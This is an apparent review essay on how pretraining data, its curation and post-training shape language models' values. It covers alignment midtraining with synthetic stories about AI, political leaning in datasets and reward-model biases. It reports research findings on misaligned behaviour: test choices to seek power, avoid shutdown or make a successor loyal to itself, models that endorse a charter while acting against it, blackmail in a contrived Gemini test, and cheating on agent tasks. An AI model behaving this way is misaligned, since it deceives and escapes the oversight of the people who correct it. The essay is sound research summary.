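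*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) directly addresses whose interests count. It describes training models on documents meant to instil compassion, and argues that these are more effective than examples of instructions and answers, but full training runs were too expensive to compare the two cleanly.

The other premise, that curation shapes categories, is well supported for fine distinctions between objects and for specialised facts. For social groups and for the dialects that text filters remove, most of the evidence shows how curation changes the data, not how it affects the models trained on that data.

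### Training a model on stories about AI

The best evidence concerns the category of AI assistants. Web text contains many descriptions of AI, from HAL 9000 to research papers on deceptive models. A model told "You are an AI assistant" has to predict how such an assistant would behave, and it may rely on these descriptions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether these descriptions affect a model's choices.

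The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. Only the text about AI differed. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, a blocklist removed general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and they repeated some of the remaining text to make up the difference.

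The other two models trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents as news articles, research papers, film plots and other formats. Each one describes an AI making a difficult choice and explains why the AI rejected the alternative. The AIs behave well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

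To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misaligned action would always help an AI pursue its own ends, for example by gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action.

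| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 |

Removing text about AI made the models choose the misaligned action less often, and adding good examples had a much larger effect. In a further test, doing both gave about the same result as adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding good examples matters more than removing bad ones.

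### What the questions measure

Each question had two options, so a model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. A model that always picked the first option would too, because the researchers presented every question in both orders. The scores of 45% and 51% are close to 50%, so they don't show that either model reliably chooses to misbehave. Either model could still have firm preferences on particular questions. Guessing is an unlikely explanation for the 31% score and can't explain the 9% score.

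The added documents were also very close to the test. The researchers generated them from the 2,671 article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, so the model given aligned examples had in effect been trained on the answers. To check for this, they held back the 1,503 textbook questions. The aligned examples worked just as well on those questions, while the misaligned examples had no effect.

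The held-out questions are a fairer test, but they still closely resemble the other set. The same language model wrote both sets in the same format, and midtraining had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with that format. A model could do well on both sets by learning to pick whichever option sounds more cooperative. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that one-off choices between two answers are a simple measure, and that their models were too weak for tests in which an AI carries out a long task.

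Each dataset also produced only one model. The published error bars cover different wordings of the prompt, not the variation between training runs.

### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training. It began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. This stage used 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. The next stage was DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers.

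When the prompt asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model given aligned examples. Both models had the same post-training, so the 25-point difference must come from the earlier data or from chance variation between runs.

The model given misaligned examples ended up with a lower rate than the unfiltered model, with or without that prompt. This result is hard to explain if models just imitate the AIs they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that the bad examples may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to correct, as toxic text seemed to do in the 4chan experiment. The documents may also have helped by discussing such dilemmas at length, since even the misaligned ones describe the better option.

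The timing of the examples also mattered. When the researchers added misaligned examples only late in training, the resulting increase in misaligned choices did survive post-training. Aligned examples also worked well when added late. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 13.2% for a model trained on aligned examples throughout and 15.2% for one trained on about a tenth as many, all in a short stage at the end.

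Adding the aligned examples throughout training lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%, and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. The examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly.

### Follow-ups with stronger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Safety training might have hidden the documents' effect, and the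 post-training included none.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller, and all three chose the aligned action much more often than the earlier models had. This pattern did not hold on tests that resembled the documents less. The models given aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on most of the chat tests, and the model given misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. All three had similar average scores on tests where they acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating.

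Models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well in chat as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more salient to the models, however the AIs in the documents behaved. This would also help explain Tice and colleagues' awkward result. However, OpenAI added the documents after pretraining and used about a sixteenth as many tokens of them, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if they had been present from the start.

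In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how easily later training can override the effect of such documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to crews. The clerks have a charter with rules for sharing the work that don't depend on price, but a clerk could instead choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained the largest model, which has 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter.

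The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, so the documents had determined how it interpreted ambiguous examples. But when they replaced 164 of the assignments with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

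In conversation, that model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew. A model can therefore state and endorse a set of values without acting on them. The clerks' world is simple and fictional, and most conditions had only one training run, but the effect appeared at several model sizes.

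Other follow-ups have been more positive. Baines and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic found that documents about the principles behind its Claude models improved behaviour in unfamiliar agent tests, and that this improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. Another team also found benefits, but they weakened when models had to resist active pressure. The type of document and the later training both seem to matter. None of these experiments changed the data from the start of pretraining.

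### Political text and political leanings

Studies of political content examine ordinary training data rather than documents written for an experiment. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three families of open models, excluding code and mathematics. They used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

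| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

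On average, 5.4% of the documents used before post-training were political, compared with 2.5% of those used in post-training. The political documents used in post-training leaned much further to the left.

These counts depend heavily on the labelling. In a check on news articles, the method wrongly labelled 14% of neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. About 94% of the documents in Dolma 3 received the neutral label, so even a much lower error rate on ordinary web pages could account for a good part of the text labelled as political. The method also missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, which would make the data look less left-leaning than it is.

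Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, they scored the training documents by

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. If 60 documents support a policy and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, they asked for agreement or disagreement with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They varied the wording and repeated each question, which gave 2,160 answers per statement.

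The models' stances correlated with those in their pretraining data at 0.88. Most of the models already showed this match before post-training, which is evidence against post-training being the only source. But a correlation across eight issues doesn't establish cause, which is particularly hard to do in this study because the pretraining datasets had very similar stances. A model's opinions would therefore match another model's data nearly as well as its own.

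The datasets have much the same political leaning even though their makers filtered them differently, which also weakens the case that curation shapes values. The leaning may come mostly from what people publish and what crawlers collect. Alternatively, the methods that curators share may shift every dataset in the same direction. Comparing the datasets with the raw crawl could help tell these explanations apart.

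Some evidence is more direct. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that political biases in pretraining text carry over into a model's predictions on later tasks. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training can make a model seem neutral while leaving its partisan structure intact.

### Differences that survive identical training

Another way to look for pretraining's influence is to give different pretrained models the same post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn to produce the ones people prefer. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model.

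One study examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It used each model to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference appeared even between two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data.

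To trace the difference back, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the underlying language models give to each word:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. If "freedom" has a probability of 0.05 in Gemma and 0.40 in Llama, its score is 0.225 × log 8, or about 0.47. If "love" has a probability of 0.50 in Gemma and 0.10 in Llama, its score is about −0.48. The first factor keeps the score near zero for words that are very unlikely in both models, even if they are a thousand times likelier in one than in the other.

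When the researchers compared two small assistant models, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma assistants, and the gap generally grew with model size. The preference for words about achievement or relationships also appeared in the two pretrained models the researchers tested, before any post-training. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was durable.

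This is good evidence that something from pretraining survives. It's weaker evidence about curation, because Llama and Gemma differ in design and training method as well as data. One-word answers are also limited evidence of how a model behaves. The Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring words still included more about relationships than about achievement.

### The case for post-training

The rival view is that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and its values from post-training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment.

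Controlled experiments show that post-training can move a model's opinions a very long way. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They fine-tuned models on mixtures that ranged from entirely one group's answers to entirely the other's, then calculated

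agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives each group's majority answer. Starting from one pretrained Llama model, fine-tuning alone produced versions whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99. On questions that the training data covered, the models also exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples took one side, the model took that side on more than 70% of the questions.

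Later training could not always undo a preference. A second round of fine-tuning on a balanced mixture brought every version back to about even. DPO on the same mixture changed them little, and no mixture could restore the balance in some training sequences that included reinforcement learning. If the effects of early fine-tuning can persist, those of pretraining might too. The models also changed less on questions that the fine-tuning data did not cover, so earlier training could have more influence on those answers.

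Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the values of an OLMo 3 model through its whole training. They used 43,960 requests, each of which forces a choice between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness and humour" and "mental health sensitivity". A language model judged which value each answer favoured. They then gave every value a score s, so that the probability of value i winning against value j is

1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

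If two values have equal scores, each wins half the time. A value that scores one point higher than another wins about 73% of the time.

The rankings changed most during fine-tuning on dialogues and during DPO, and very little during reinforcement learning. Values related to safety rose during fine-tuning and fell during DPO, although the developers had selected the preference data carefully. Much of the change reflected how often the model refused requests. *Value Drifts* (2025) had found that preference training affected values less, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets often express nearly the same values.

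Sun and colleagues also tried to predict the changes from the training data by measuring how closely the data matched the model's representation of each value. Their predictions were usually better than chance, but they describe the overall results as somewhat inconclusive. In one case, the model's own answers were already safer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data, and the model became less safe even though the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones.

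All the OLMo versions in that study came from one pretraining run, so comparing them can't show how different pretraining data would have changed the outcome. A large shift in post-training doesn't rule out a lasting effect of pretraining. Tice and colleagues' unfiltered model also changed considerably in post-training but still ended up far from the model given aligned examples.

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* has a similar limit. It reports that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to contribute little to these properties in Gemini, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining.

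### Deleting examples and replacing them

Deleting the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove it, even though this should work if fine-tuning causes the trait. In June 2026, Engels and Nanda explored why in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. They studied three behaviors of Gemini models: expressing distress when a user keeps telling them they are wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test.

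Researchers trained a pretrained Gemini model on different sets of answers to 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. After training on answers from another Gemini model, it doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. These behaviors largely disappeared when it was trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from other companies' models. Pretraining had therefore not fixed the behaviors in place. Distress depended more on the choice of prompts than on the source of the answers, and may partly reflect the pretrained model.

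Engels and Nanda then looked at the 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Using OLMo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for all the others removed doubts about the date from the model's responses. Dropping the 734 prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play.

They offer several possible explanations. Milder signs of the trait may remain in other examples, or the remaining answers may imply the kind of assistant that would also have the trait. If the data leaves some behaviour open, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Anthropic has also described how a model can pick up another model's traits from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, even after a filter has removed every reference to the trait. That effect requires both models to start from the same initial model, so it probably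 doesn't explain the Gemini results.

These results resemble Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI. Suppose a developer deletes every page that calls clay stoves primitive. The model may still learn a negative view of them from other pages about poverty or outdated technology. Adding pages that describe clay stoves as a practical choice would give it a positive view to learn instead. A curator who only filters may therefore have less control over a model's values than one who also adds or rewrites text.

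### Whether the question is underexamined

Researchers have studied this question more since 2025. Tice and colleagues called their work the first controlled study of whether text about AI in pretraining data affects alignment, and several teams followed it up within months. But most of the later studies further trained already pretrained models on special documents, which doesn't test the filters that determine what goes into the other 99% of the data.

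*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that pretraining curation greatly affects what models can do and tend to do. It cites three studies, including Tice and colleagues' and the work on removing hazardous biology from pretraining data, which concerned knowledge more than values. It also describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that retraining a model for every candidate mixture of pretraining data is often infeasible, so developers rely on rules of thumb and small experiments. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' main experiment on post-training covered 495 combinations of 11 mixtures, five training sequences, three models and three ways of dividing the public.

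Cost is a weaker reason for large companies to skip such experiments than it is for universities. A cluster of 1,000 such chips could finish one of these runs in 20 hours. Leading companies may well have done similar experiments without publishing them. Baines and colleagues say their own methods probably don't reflect current practice at these companies, and they call for more openness.

Companies sometimes disclose specific problems. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that certain datasets had caused a Claude model to hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned AI, a problem the company corrected with further training. Routine filtering gets less attention, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found that disclosure of harm filters has declined.

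The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template for this summary covers the main data sources and, in general terms, how the developer respected copyright and removed illegal material. It doesn't require providers to say which examples of good writing they used to train a quality classifier, or which subjects lost the most text to filtering. Even a complete summary may therefore not be enough for an outsider to link a model's values to its curators' choices.
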